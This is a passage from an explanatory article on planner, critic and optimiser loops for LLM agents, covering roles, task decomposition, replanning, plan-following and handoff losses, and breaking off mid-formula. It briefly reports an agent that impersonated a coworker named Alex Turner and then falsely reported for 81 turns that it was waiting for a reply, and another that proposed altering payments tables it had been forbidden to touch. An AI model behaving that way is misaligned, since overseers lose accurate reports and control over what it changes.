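# Planner, plan-optimiser and critic loops for LLM agents: what coordination adds and how it fails

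## The roles in a planner and critic loop

A planner and critic loop is a way of using large language models (LLMs) for a task too long to finish in one answer. One role writes a plan, another improves it, others carry out the steps, and a critic judges the work and sends back whatever falls short. Developers use such loops for programming, research and controlling household robots. Each role is just a language model with its own instructions and inputs, and in many systems the same model fills every role.

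### What an agent is, and why it loses its way

A language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own it cannot look anything up or change a file. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action such as a search or a command, software called the harness performs it and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the agent, which picks the next action, from the harness, which runs the tools, stores the notes and handles retries.

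The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens. It holds the instructions, the history of the run and the results of earlier actions. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists a window of 1 million tokens for that model, released in November 2026. Long runs exceed even this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mentions runs of a simulated vending business that exceed 20 million tokens. A model's recall of any one item also gets worse as the number of tokens in the window rises, an effect engineers call context rot.

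Plain arithmetic also works against long runs. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and never repairs a mistake, its chance of getting through *t* steps is *p*^*t*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to give the longest task an agent completes with success rate *s*:

*H* ≈ ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% that rises to about 693 steps. Small gains in reliability therefore let agents complete much longer tasks, which fits the trend measured by the research group METR. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the length of task that advanced agents can complete has doubled about every seven months, and about every four months for recent models.

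The formula assumes a constant error rate, which is too optimistic for some models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words with numbers attached, told them which word to look up at each turn, and asked for a running sum, so the task required no planning. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of a faultless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted more wrong answers in the history, the models made more new mistakes. Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before answering, did not show this effect, so it probably matters less for today's leading models than for those of early 2025.

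Agents also fail on long tasks for reasons that have less to do with arithmetic. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gradually lengthened tasks in four settings, with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet as the agents. Success declined slowly at first and then collapsed. In some failures, the agent broke a rule that was still in its context window. For example, an agent told never to touch a company's payments tables later proposed deleting an index on them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a similar result for web agents, whose success fell from 40–50% to under 10% when the same task was part of a longer history, mostly because they lost track of the original objective and repeated themselves. In the experiments in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time left the right path early and rarely got back, while agents that compared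 possible futures stayed on it much longer.

Agents also tend to stop too soon. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as it approached its context limit. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that the current model still sometimes ends a turn with a list of remaining work.

Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was located. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Nothing in the system compared the state of the run with the goal. Planner and critic loops add that comparison and a plan to compare against.

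### Five roles

- The *planner* turns a goal into steps or subtasks, ideally with a note of what each step should produce.
- The *plan optimiser* rewrites, ranks or searches over candidate plans, before or during execution. Some papers call it a refiner. PIVOT, a system that Chen and colleagues describe, revises its plan repeatedly against what happens in the environment, because plans written beforehand often break constraints that only come to light in use.
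- The *executor* carries out a step with tools. Some papers say worker or generator.
- The *critic* judges a plan or a result and returns a verdict, usually with comments. Evaluator, judge and verifier are other names for it.
- The *orchestrator* decides who acts next, merges the results and ends the run. It can be an agent, or an ordinary program with no language model in it.

Few systems keep all five roles separate. Anthropic built a long-running coding system from three agents: a planner, a generator and an evaluator. In *C-World* (2026), a project on agents that operate computers, the planner is also the critic. After each step, it compares the result with the current subgoal and marks the subgoal complete or pending. A critic can also use a compiler, a test suite or another external check, meaning a test whose verdict does not come from a language model.

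### The loop, step by step

Most planner and critic loops are variations on one procedure. It starts with a goal, a list of constraints, a set of tools, and limits on rounds and spending. A round is one pass of proposal, criticism and revision.

1. Draft the plan. The planner receives the goal, the constraints and the list of tools. It returns an ordered list of steps with the expected result of each. It stops when every part of the goal has a step.
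2. Judge the plan. The critic receives the goal, the constraints and the plan. It returns an acceptance, or a rejection with comments, and stops after that one verdict. Acceptance leads to step 4 and rejection to step 3.
3. Improve the plan. The plan optimiser receives the plan, the comments and any results so far. It returns a revised plan and stops when it has dealt with each comment. The plan then goes back to step 2, unless the rounds have run out, in which case the orchestrator asks a person or ends the run.
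4. Execute. The executor receives one step and the earlier results on which that step depends. It returns a result and a record of its actions. It stops when the result is ready or its allowance for the step is gone.
5. Judge the result. The critic receives the step, the expected result, the actual result and the output of any external check. It returns one of three verdicts (accept, retry, replan) and stops.
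6. Choose the next move. The orchestrator receives the verdict and the running totals of rounds and spending. It returns an instruction: take the next step, repeat this one with the comments attached, or go back to step 3. It ends the run when the critic has accepted every step and the assembled whole, or when a limit runs out. In the second case it hands over the best attempt with a note of what is missing.

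The loop needs limits because the critic may never accept the plan. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes loops that oscillate without converging because the generator cannot satisfy the verifier's comments. It recommends a maximum number of rounds and a fallback, such as handing the task to a human. *C-World* ends a run when all subgoals are complete, the turns have run out, or the agent has repeatedly done nothing.

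### A trip in two rounds

Suppose a traveller wants three days by the sea for at most €600, including a boat tour and a museum. The planner drafts the first plan below.

| Item | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Return train | €140 | €140 |
| Two nights' lodging | €260 (hotel) | €190 (guesthouse) |
| Meals for three days | €120 | €120 |
| Boat tour | €95 | €95 |
| Museum ticket | €20 | €20 |
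| Local transport | €25 | €25 |
| Total | €660 | €590 |

In the first round, the critic adds up the prices and rejects the plan. It reports that the plan includes both requested activities but costs €660, which is €60 over the €600 limit. The plan optimiser could save enough by dropping the boat tour, but the traveller asked for it, so the optimiser swaps the hotel for a guesthouse at €95 a night, saving €70. In the second round, the critic finds a total of €590 with both activities still in place and accepts the plan.

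The critic's most useful contribution here is its detailed comment. If it had returned only "too expensive", the optimiser would have had to guess how much to cut and might have cut the wrong thing. A critic instructed only to check whether a plan is good does even worse because, as Anthropic warns, a verifier without stated criteria tends to approve whatever it receives. Adding up the costs doesn't require a language model, and a spreadsheet would do it more reliably. A well-built loop would therefore give the critic the total from an external check and use the critic for questions a spreadsheet can't settle, such as whether the days are too crowded.

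### Judging the plan and judging the result

Everything in the trip example happened before anyone booked anything, when rejecting a plan wastes only some tokens. But the critic has only the plan's own figures to work from. If the guesthouse has since raised its price to €105 a night, the trip costs €610, and the critic can't discover this by rereading the plan. The executor finds the new price when it tries to book, and a critic that judges results can then send the plan back for revision.

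Criticism of a result rests on better evidence than criticism of a plan, but it can come too late to act on. The train tickets may already be paid for, for example. Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint is not always safe either, because it can repeat actions it has already committed, including payments, as Wang, Wen and colleagues point out. It therefore makes sense to put the plan critic before any step that is hard to undo.

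Another reason to keep both the plan critic and the result critic is that a planner and executor can fail in two ways. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an executor that departs from a sound plan and one that faithfully carries out a plan that does not suit the task. A plan critic cannot catch a departure that has not happened yet. A result critic that only compares the steps with the plan will pass a bad plan that was faithfully executed, so it also needs the original goal.

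A verdict on a result also has to go to the right role. In the household-robot system of *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026), the critic advises the planners and the executor but doesn't alter them. If the robot is told to pick up an apple but none is in view, the critic first tells the executor to turn and look again. If that fails, the critic refers the problem to the high-level planner, which reconsiders the task.

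### One model in turn, or separate agents

The simplest version of the loop uses one model and one context window. The model writes a plan, then is prompted to criticise it, and then to revise it. No information is lost between roles because the whole history stays in context, but that history also contains whatever led the model into its mistake. For models without thinking, Sinha and colleagues found that deleting the earlier turns reduced the tendency to repeat errors, while prompting the models to verify their own answers did not eliminate it.

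Separate agents each have their own context window and receive only what is in a handoff, the message or file one agent uses to pass work to another. They can run on the same model or different ones. *C-World* uses one LLM for both planner and actor. *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2024), a post by LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, suggests a large model for planning and smaller ones for the individual steps.

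The drawback of separation is lost detail. According to Anthropic, a subagent, which is an agent that works on part of a task for a coordinating agent, may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. This keeps the coordinator's context window clear, but the subagent chooses what to leave out, and important details are often gone after several such handoffs. A critic needs enough of the executor's history to tell what the executor did, but if it sees too much, it may inherit the executor's mistake.

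### Where the loop came from

The split between a role that sets subgoals and roles that pursue them is older than language models. Chen and colleagues trace it to "feudal" reinforcement learning, in which a manager program assigned subgoals to workers. For language models, the usual starting point is ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. A ReAct agent writes a thought, takes an action, reads the observation and repeats. LangChain's developers criticised this design because it needs a model call for every tool call and plans for only one sub-problem at a time. In their plan-and-execute design, a planner writes all the steps first, executors carry them out, and the model then either finishes or writes a follow-up plan. They based it loosely on a paper about "plan-and-solve" prompting and on Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI project. A related design, ReWOO, lets later steps refer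 to earlier results by variable name, so the software can fill in the values without calling the planner again.

The critic's role in the loop took shape in 2023. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, one model writes an answer, comments on it and uses the comments to rewrite it. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, the agent writes down what went wrong after a failure, and the next attempt starts with that note in its context. Frameworks with named roles followed the same year. AutoGen, from Microsoft Research and its collaborators, let developers build agents that work by exchanging messages, and tools and people could join the conversation. MetaGPT copied the structure of a software company, with a product manager, an architect, engineers and a tester who hand each other written documents such as requirements and designs. Current systems tend to fix less of this in advance.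 *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that received only lead and helper roles, general tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises many companies to fold their planners back into a single agent, since the extra agents are often not worth adding.

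## How a planner divides a task and hands out the parts

A planner has to decide where one piece of work ends and the next begins, which pieces can run at the same time, and how much to tell each executor. A good division speeds up the work and keeps a mistake in one piece from affecting the others. Some tasks are better left whole, such as the crafting problems in the PlanCraft benchmark.

### Lists, graphs and hierarchies

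The simplest plan is an ordered list. For a seaside trip, the steps might be to choose the dates, find a train, find lodging, find a boat tour and put the itinerary together. An orchestrator only needs a counter to work through the list. But the list doesn't show which steps depend on earlier ones. The lodging search might need the train's arrival time, or the planner might just have written the train down first. Without that information, the orchestrator has to run the steps one at a time, and if one fails, it has to assume that every later step may be affected.

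A dependency graph records those reasons. Each subtask is a node, and an arrow from the dates to the train search means that the train search needs the dates. The graph must be a directed acyclic graph, meaning that its arrows never form a circle, because subtasks in a circle would wait for each other forever. The three searches depend on the dates but not on each other, so three executors can do them at once. If choosing the dates takes two minutes, each search five and the itinerary three, doing the subtasks one by one takes 20 minutes, while running the searches in parallel cuts the total to 10. A fourth executor would not help, because the longest chain of dependent subtasks still takes 10 minutes. The graph also limits repairs, since only the itinerary has to wait for a new result when the boat search fails.

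A hierarchy divides the goal into subgoals and the subgoals into steps. The planner can leave details for later, writing "find somewhere to sleep" before anyone has looked at prices. If one hotel is full, the executor can try another under the same subgoal without returning to the planner. Anthropic's long-running coding system similarly uses a high-level specification that leaves the technical detail to the builder. *Hierarchical Planning Agent for Web-Browsing Tasks* describes a web agent that keeps its plan as an AND/OR tree and changes the tree during the run. Every branch under an AND node has to succeed, while one is enough under an OR node. "Hotel or guesthouse" would be an OR node, so the plan already includes a fallback if the first choice fails.

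Hierarchical plans tend to be long. In experiments by Oota and colleagues on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, hierarchical plans had 10 to 13 executable units per task, compared with about four for plans that the agent revised step by step. The agents finished every unit of a hierarchical plan before their budget ran out in only 30–41% of tasks. They still completed more tasks with hierarchical plans than with the shorter ones (84% compared with 63% for the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash), so an agent evidently doesn't have to finish the whole plan to reach the goal.

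### A fixed plan or a new one after each result

A plan fixed at the start takes little compute, but it can only contain what the planner knew at the time. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must follow the top contributor to a software project. The planner doesn't know who this is, so the first plan is just to identify and follow them. Once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the planner can write a new plan that includes the name. The new plan also serves as a memory, which is useful because the executor discards old web pages as it goes.

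Erdogan and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, as the planner and another as the executor, which clicks and types on web pages. Plans to train on were hard to get because a strong model that had never seen the websites wrote plans that didn't fit them. The researchers instead had an agent attempt tasks, kept the runs that a scoring model judged successful, and asked a teacher model to reconstruct the plan behind each run, tying every step to actions the agent had taken. GPT-4o then wrote 10,000 more plans modelled on these, and another 5,000 for the kinds of task on which the planner had failed.

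The main test was WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of 165 tasks on simulated websites. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 36.97% |
| Untrained | 14.21% | 23.63% |
| Trained, plan fixed at the start | 29.63% | 43.63% |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.24% | 53.94% |
| As above, with written reasoning before each plan and action | not tested | 57.58% |

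An untrained planner helped the untrained executor a little, but it cut the trained executor's success from 37% to 24%. The trained executor could already work out its own steps, and following bad plans made it do worse. With a trained planner, it did better than it had alone, and replanning added another ten percentage points. A version built on the open model QwQ-32B reached 81.36% on WebVoyager, which uses real websites.

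These results don't isolate the value of having two roles, because the trained planner had thousands of examples that the executor working alone never received. WebRL, a single model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 49.1% on the same benchmark, which is higher than the fixed plan's score and lower only than replanning's. The models are also old, and a current model probably needs less teaching about how websites work. Other groups still use a separate planner, though. In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues also train one on plans from a stronger model, and theirs plugs into an existing executor.

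Plan-and-Act calls the planner after every action, which Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge is slow and wasteful. Research is divided on how often to replan. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* favours planning afresh each time. Its method, FLARE, simulates where several actions would lead, takes one action, and then simulates again. Its experiments show that one early choice can decide the outcome. All the strategies compared did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all failed when they forced a tempting wrong one. But FLARE's analysis assumes that the agent knows the environment's rules exactly, which makes looking ahead reliable. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) found that agents did better when they planned at intermediate intervals than when they planned at every step or never planned. Replanning too often made them unstable. The researchers then trained agents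 to decide for themselves when a new plan was worth making.

A sensible compromise is to replan when a result contradicts the plan's assumptions. The orchestrator can then use a dependency graph to determine how much of the plan to reopen.

### Giving each subtask its own context

Task-Decoupled Planning (TDP) requires no training and combines a dependency graph with strict limits on what each role may read. Li, Xu and colleagues designed it in *Beyond Entangled Planning* (2026) because most agents reason over a single growing history. The details of a flight search, for example, are still in view when the agent is choosing a hotel.

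1. A supervisor, which acts as both top-level planner and orchestrator, divides the task into a dependency graph and writes a self-contained description of each subtask.
2. It picks the subtasks whose prerequisites are complete. For each one it assembles a small context from the description and the results of those prerequisites.
3. A planner writes a plan for that subtask alone, and an executor carries it out action by action. Neither receives the history of the rest of the task.
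4. After every action the supervisor marks the subtask as ongoing, complete or failed. If the results conflict with the plan, the planner repairs the plan for this subtask and leaves the others as they are.
5. When a batch of subtasks has ended, the supervisor revises the graph. It can add or remove subtasks, or write new facts into the descriptions of those still to come.

In one of their examples, a traveller wants to visit Illinois without saying which cities. The first subtask picks the cities, and then the flight and hotel searches can both begin. The flight search finds no return flight from Peoria to Colorado Springs on the planned date, so its planner looks at other kinds of transport while the hotel search continues unchanged. This works as long as the subtasks are independent. If the alternative costs €80 more and both searches draw on one budget, the hotel planner will use an outdated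 budget figure until the supervisor next revises the graph.

Li, Xu and colleagues compared TDP with a single step-by-step ReAct agent and with the Plan-and-Act loop. All three ran on the same two general-purpose models, so Plan-and-Act ran without its trained planner. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, ScienceWorld simulates simple science experiments, and TravelPlanner tests itinerary planning under many constraints. In each cell, the first number is for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the second is for GPT-4o.

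| Method | HotpotQA, correct answers | ScienceWorld, average reward out of 100 | TravelPlanner, plans meeting every constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 72%, 73% | 58.3, 50.6 | 0%, 0% |
| Plan-and-Act | 57%, 48% | 45.4, 49.7 | 0.8%, 2.5% |
| TDP | 73%, 69% | 56.2, 53.2 | 0.8%, 0% |

TDP did clearly better than Plan-and-Act on the first two benchmarks and roughly tied with ReAct. On TravelPlanner, every method failed almost completely, and a score of 0.8% means one acceptable itinerary out of 120. The paper reports 34% on TravelPlanner for TDP with DeepSeek-V3.2, but that is the average of six scores, one of which measures only whether the agent delivered a plan.

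On HotpotQA, TDP wrote about 1,750 tokens per task with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1,360 with GPT-4o, 82% fewer than Plan-and-Act in both cases. On ScienceWorld, it wrote 70–75% fewer. Plan-and-Act keeps rewriting the plan for the whole task, including parts that the latest result did not affect, while TDP rewrites only the plan for the current subtask. The comparison counts only output tokens and leaves out ReAct, so it shows that local repair uses far fewer output tokens than global repair, but not that TDP uses fewer than a single agent with no written plan.

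### Whether executors follow the plan

All of these designs rely on the executor to follow the plan. Oota and colleagues tested this with three recent open models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model chose one of four ways of planning and wrote a plan to match. A predefined plan stays fixed, while a sequential plan changes after each step. In a hierarchical plan, workers receive subgoals. In search, the agent carries out several candidate plans and a judge picks the best run. The researchers then put the plan into the context window of an ordinary ReAct agent, and a program checked whether the agent carried out the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

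The agents usually did not keep to the plan. On ALFWorld, the web benchmark Mind2Web and the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, about 22–45% of runs kept the declared structure, except for Gemma's runs on SWE-bench, where the figure was 12%. On WebArena, it was 42–68%. Agents kept to longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. These percentages are rough because even people find it hard to judge whether a run followed its plan. Two human annotators agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the checking program agreed with them about as well.

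An executor that departs from a plan may be improving on it. To test whether departures did harm, Oota and colleagues built a separate executor for each way of planning, with ordinary program code enforcing the structure. For a hierarchical plan, for example, the code sends the work out branch by branch, so this step doesn't depend on the model following the plan. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success on ALFWorld rose from 48% with the plan in the context window to 92% with search, the best enforced pattern. On SWE-bench it rose from 36% to 44% with an enforced hierarchical plan. Some of the ALFWorld gain came from search getting several attempts at each task. But when the researchers gave a plain ReAct agent three attempts and the same judge, search still led by 12 to 38 percentage points on ALFWorld, depending on the model. Showing the agent a plan without enforcing it had little effect by comparison,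 and on Mind2Web agents did slightly worse with a plan in view than with none.

Forcing the executor to follow the plan doesn't help when the plan is unsuitable, and may make things worse because the executor can no longer depart from it. The models were poor at choosing how to plan. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 72% of tasks when it chose its own planning method, compared with 92% when the researchers made it use search every time. Its choices, like those of the other models, suited individual tasks no better than the same choices shuffled randomly among the tasks.

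Another language model also could not pick out the good plans by reading them. It graded the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and the grades had almost no relation to success (the correlation never exceeded 0.18). Qwen's search plans got the lowest average grade of any type, 1.94, but led to the most completed tasks. A critic that sees only the plan may have the same problem.

Poor selection may have a simpler remedy than teaching models to choose, however. On the benchmarks where the researchers checked, three attempts with the best fixed pattern did about as well as picking the ideal pattern for every task, which had looked valuable at first. A developer could therefore try the patterns on a sample of tasks and enforce the best one in code.

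### Different readings of the same situation

An executor that follows a sound plan can still fail if it misunderstands the situation the plan was made for. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, studied this in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and in the simple grid worlds of MiniGrid. In one Sokoban run, the planner gave a feasible subgoal, but the executor misread a box's position as one column too far right. It pushed right twice instead of right and then up, and the box got permanently stuck.

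To detect such cases, the researchers had both roles fill in the same short form about the current state, and a program compared the answers. The planner and executor contradicted each other at least once in 85% of failed runs, while the executor ignored its subgoal in only 31%. They disagreed even when both roles used the same model. With screenshots as input, two copies of Claude Opus 5 disagreed at 26.5% of handoffs and two copies of GPT-5.6-sol at 41.6%. When the researchers described the grid in text instead, those rates fell to 9.6% and 2.5%, so much of the disagreement came from misreading the screenshots.

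The 85% figure alone doesn't prove that disagreement causes failure, because a run with many handoffs has many chances to contain a disagreement. Experiments that gave the executor the relevant facts about the state provide better evidence. When a subgoal was impossible, GPT-5.6-sol as executor handed it back to the planner 0.4% of the time without those facts and 94.5% of the time with them. Adding irrelevant text of the same length made no difference.

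Their remedy, ConPAct, pauses whenever the two forms differ, shows both roles the disputed entries, and lets them discuss before the next action. With GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the sister model GPT-5.6-terra as executor, this raised success on MiniGrid from 38.6% to 54.4%. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, it added only about one percentage point. A short form can hold the state of a grid game but not that of most office work. Comparing the forms also cannot reveal a misreading that both roles share.

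### What a handoff loses

In Sokoban, both roles can see the board. More often, the coordinator has only a short report from an agent that has read something longer, and the report has to leave things out. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) ask which omissions do the most damage. The 31 October 2026 version uses the example of a service centre that has more appointments than staff, where an outside provider could take over some of the appointments. A specialist agent reads the record for each appointment and sends a short report to a coordinator, which can also open a full record at a cost.

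Suppose each report can take only two values. A specialist could send what Ao and colleagues call a location report, either "provider A is available" or "provider A is not available". Or it could send a status report, either "someone is available" or "no one is available". Both reports are true and equally short, but they leave the coordinator with different work. A positive location report identifies whom to call, but a negative one leaves open whether anyone else is available. A positive status report shows that an appointment can go to an outside provider, but the coordinator still has to open the record to get the name.

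Suppose there are four appointments and enough staff for three. Each appointment has a 60% chance of having an outside provider, who is equally likely to be any of six people. By Ao and colleagues' formula, the coordinator has to open 1.13 records on average if every specialist sends a location report, 0.97 if every specialist sends a status report, and 0.87 if two send location reports and two send status reports. The coordinator therefore does best by giving different instructions to specialists with identical jobs. Ao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such allocation problems with independent records, no other reporting scheme of the same length beats the best combination of these two kinds of report.

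The advantage grows with the number of appointments. With 128 tasks and a shortage of 32, the best mix needs 24.1 reads on average, against 32.0 for status reports alone and 34.6 for location reports alone. When language agents played the roles in 24 small cases, every scheme led to the right decision because the coordinator could always go back to the records. The mix needed 1.00 further reads per case, against 1.46 for location reports and 1.58 for status reports.

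The usefulness of one agent's report can also depend on what the other agents report. Suppose two records each contain a slot number from 00 to 99, and an appointment is possible only if the numbers match. If both specialists report the first digit and the digits agree, ten candidates remain, and the coordinator may need ten checks to find out whether the numbers match. If one specialist reports the first digit and the other reports the last, only one candidate remains, and two checks are enough. Ao and colleagues prove a general form of this result and add that the gain shrinks when matches are rare, because two different first digits rule out a match at once.

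A report that lets the coordinator answer the most requests immediately can also omit the fact that takes the most work to find again. Suppose a centre has ten regular resources, each either free or busy, and one backup that could be in any of 1,024 places. A ten-bit report can give either the state of all ten resources or the location of the backup. If each regular resource is requested more often than the backup, reporting the ten resources produces the most immediate correct answers. But when someone needs the backup, the coordinator may have to check 1,023 places. If the report had given the backup's location instead, no request would take more than one check.

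Ao and colleagues split the coordinator's risk of a wrong decision into two parts. If *H* is the information it holds, then

risk = *V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*)

*V*(*H*) is the lowest risk anyone could achieve with the information *H*, and *e*(*H*) is the extra risk from using it badly. Suppose the coordinator knows only that one of six equally likely providers is available, and has to name one without opening the record. The best it can do is guess among the six, so *V*(*H*) is 5/6. If it names someone outside the six, it is certain to be wrong, and *e*(*H*) is the remaining 1/6. A reviewer with the same information can catch that mistake and remove *e*(*H*), but can't get the risk below 5/6 without opening the record, which reduces *V*(*H*) to zero.

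Ao and colleagues tested this on eight service assignments. A planner that saw only location reports got five right. A reviewer given the proposal and the same reports also got five right, while one that could open the records got all eight, after an average of 2.25 further reads per case. The researchers also calculated the best possible decision for each set of reports, and the planner had made it every time. Its *e*(*H*) was therefore zero, and a reviewer without the records could not improve on its proposals. That reviewer might have been useful with a more careless planner. Eight cases are very few, so the calculation explains the result better than the score does.

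The March 2026 version focused instead on a theorem that no network of agents can beat one central decision maker with the same information unless new signals, such as a tool's output or a test result, come from outside. The decision maker in the theorem is ideal, with *e*(*H*) zero by definition, so the theorem doesn't prove that a single real agent is always at least as good as a team. A real model with a crowded context window makes avoidable mistakes, and splitting up the work can still help if it reduces those mistakes by more than the handoffs add to *V*(*H*).

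## How a plan is improved before it is carried out

Some plan optimisers rewrite a plan, others search through many plans, and others learn from earlier runs. All of them need a way to tell better plans from worse ones, and they can do harm when that judgement is unreliable.

### Rewriting a plan

*Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three separate planning roles. An actor (the planner) writes the plan, a critic judges it and a refiner (the plan optimiser) rewrites it. The test environment was Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting iron or defeating a zombie. The executor, a small neural network that learns to play by reinforcement learning, gets a new plan of three subgoals every 100 steps, or sooner if it achieves them all.

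Before play begins, a language model reads the research paper that describes the game, along with some of the game's code, and produces a dependency graph of the subgoals. All three roles receive this graph as text, together with the player's surroundings and inventory.

1. The planner returns three candidate plans with a one-sentence reason for each.
2. The critic receives the candidates, the reasons and the prerequisites of every subgoal. It comments on whether each subgoal is feasible, what is missing if not, and how well the plan serves the overall goal. It then ranks the plans and returns a flag, a yes or no on whether the best one needs changing.
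3. If the flag is "no", the top-ranked plan goes straight to the executor. If it is "yes", the optimiser receives all three candidates with the comments and the ranking, and returns a final plan that may combine parts of several.

In one case, the top-ranked plan was to collect iron, make an iron pickaxe and make an iron sword. The critic pointed out that the player had no wood and no furnace, and set the flag to "yes". The optimiser's final plan was to defeat a skeleton, place a furnace and collect the iron.

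The flag is there because language models tend to revise plans that are already fine. In a test without it, the top-ranked plan was to place a table, collect stone and make a stone pickaxe, and the critic found every step feasible. But the optimiser returned the second-ranked plan unchanged, which had a furnace in place of the table, even though the critic had just pointed out that the pickaxe requires a table. The flag can be wrong, however. In another case, the critic noted that two steps of a plan needed a table nobody had placed, but still ranked that plan first and set the flag to "no".

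Crafter's score is a geometric mean of the success rates on all 22 achievements, so an agent can't score well by mastering only the easy ones. After a million training steps, the full design scored 17.6%. AdaRefiner, an earlier method with a language model as planner, scored 14.3%, and the best method without a language model scored 14.9%. Fan and colleagues also removed parts of the design one at a time.

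| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full design | 17.6% |
| No flag, so the optimiser acts every time | 16.7% |
| One model writes the plan alone | 15.4% |
| Critic but no optimiser | 15.3% |
| Random choice among the planner's candidates | 14.0% |
| Optimiser but no critic | 13.9% |
| All roles, but no graph or other game knowledge | 13.1% |

The optimiser added 2.3 percentage points when it had a critic's comments. Without them, rewriting the plan did worse than having one model write it alone. A critic without an optimiser was no better than the single model, so the benefit came from combining the two. The standard deviations are between 1.0 and 1.8 points, so the flag's apparent benefit could be due to chance. Removing the game knowledge hurt performance more than removing any role.

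Many systems rewrite the plan every time. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chain of planner, critic, refiner and solver as a baseline for its own method. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the chain raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-8B from 95.6% to 99.1%, but used about three times as many tokens. The comparison doesn't separate the refiner's contribution from the critic's.

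### Choosing among finished plans

The simplest kind of search, called best-of-N or re-ranking, is to write several complete plans, score each one and keep the best. *PlanGEN* (Parmar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the scores more reliable by first having a constraint agent list the conditions a solution must meet, such as each person's schedule and preferences when planning a meeting. A verification agent, the critic, then comments on the plan against that list and scores it from −100 to 100. PlanGEN accepts a plan that scores about 95 or more.

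If the first plan isn't good enough, a selection agent chooses how to search for a better one. It can use best-of-N or one of two methods that build plans step by step, Tree of Thoughts and REBASE. Its choice depends on how well each method has scored so far, how rarely each has been tried, and a language model's assessment of which suits the problem.

The main benchmark was NATURAL PLAN, which contains scheduling and travel problems. On its calendar problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 48.9% alone and 60.7% with PlanGEN's best-of-N. In a separate comparison, adding the selection agent to the critic raised the result from 56.1% to 59.3% on calendar problems and from 35.4% to 41.2% on trip planning. But plain best-of-N did slightly better than the selection agent on all three kinds of problem in the benchmark. The selection agent did better on competition mathematics, where it solved 55.9% of problems,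 compared with 53.9% for best-of-N.

Scoring plans against constraints made some results worse. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o answered 48.0% correctly alone, 40.4% with best-of-N and 49.4% with the selection agent. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 60.1% to 56.8% with best-of-N, although the same method raised its calendar result from 61.1% to 68.9%. The difference is probably because a critic can check a proposed meeting time against a list of schedules, but needs knowledge of physics to check whether a physics formula is the right one.

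### Searching step by step

Best-of-N wastes effort when many plans share the same bad beginning. Tree search scores partial plans instead, so it can abandon a bad beginning early. Each point in the tree is a partial plan, and each branch from it is a possible next step. Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous through programs that play Go, repeats four operations:

1. *Selection.* Start from the empty plan and follow the most promising branch at each fork until there are no more branches.
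2. *Expansion.* Add one possible next step.
3. *Simulation.* Estimate how well a plan that begins this way would turn out. The traditional method is to add random steps until the plan is complete and see how it does.
4. *Backpropagation.* Add the estimate to the running total of every step on the path, so that the next selection can use it.

To decide which branch is most promising, the program calculates

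score = *v*/*c* + *C*√(ln *P* / *c*)

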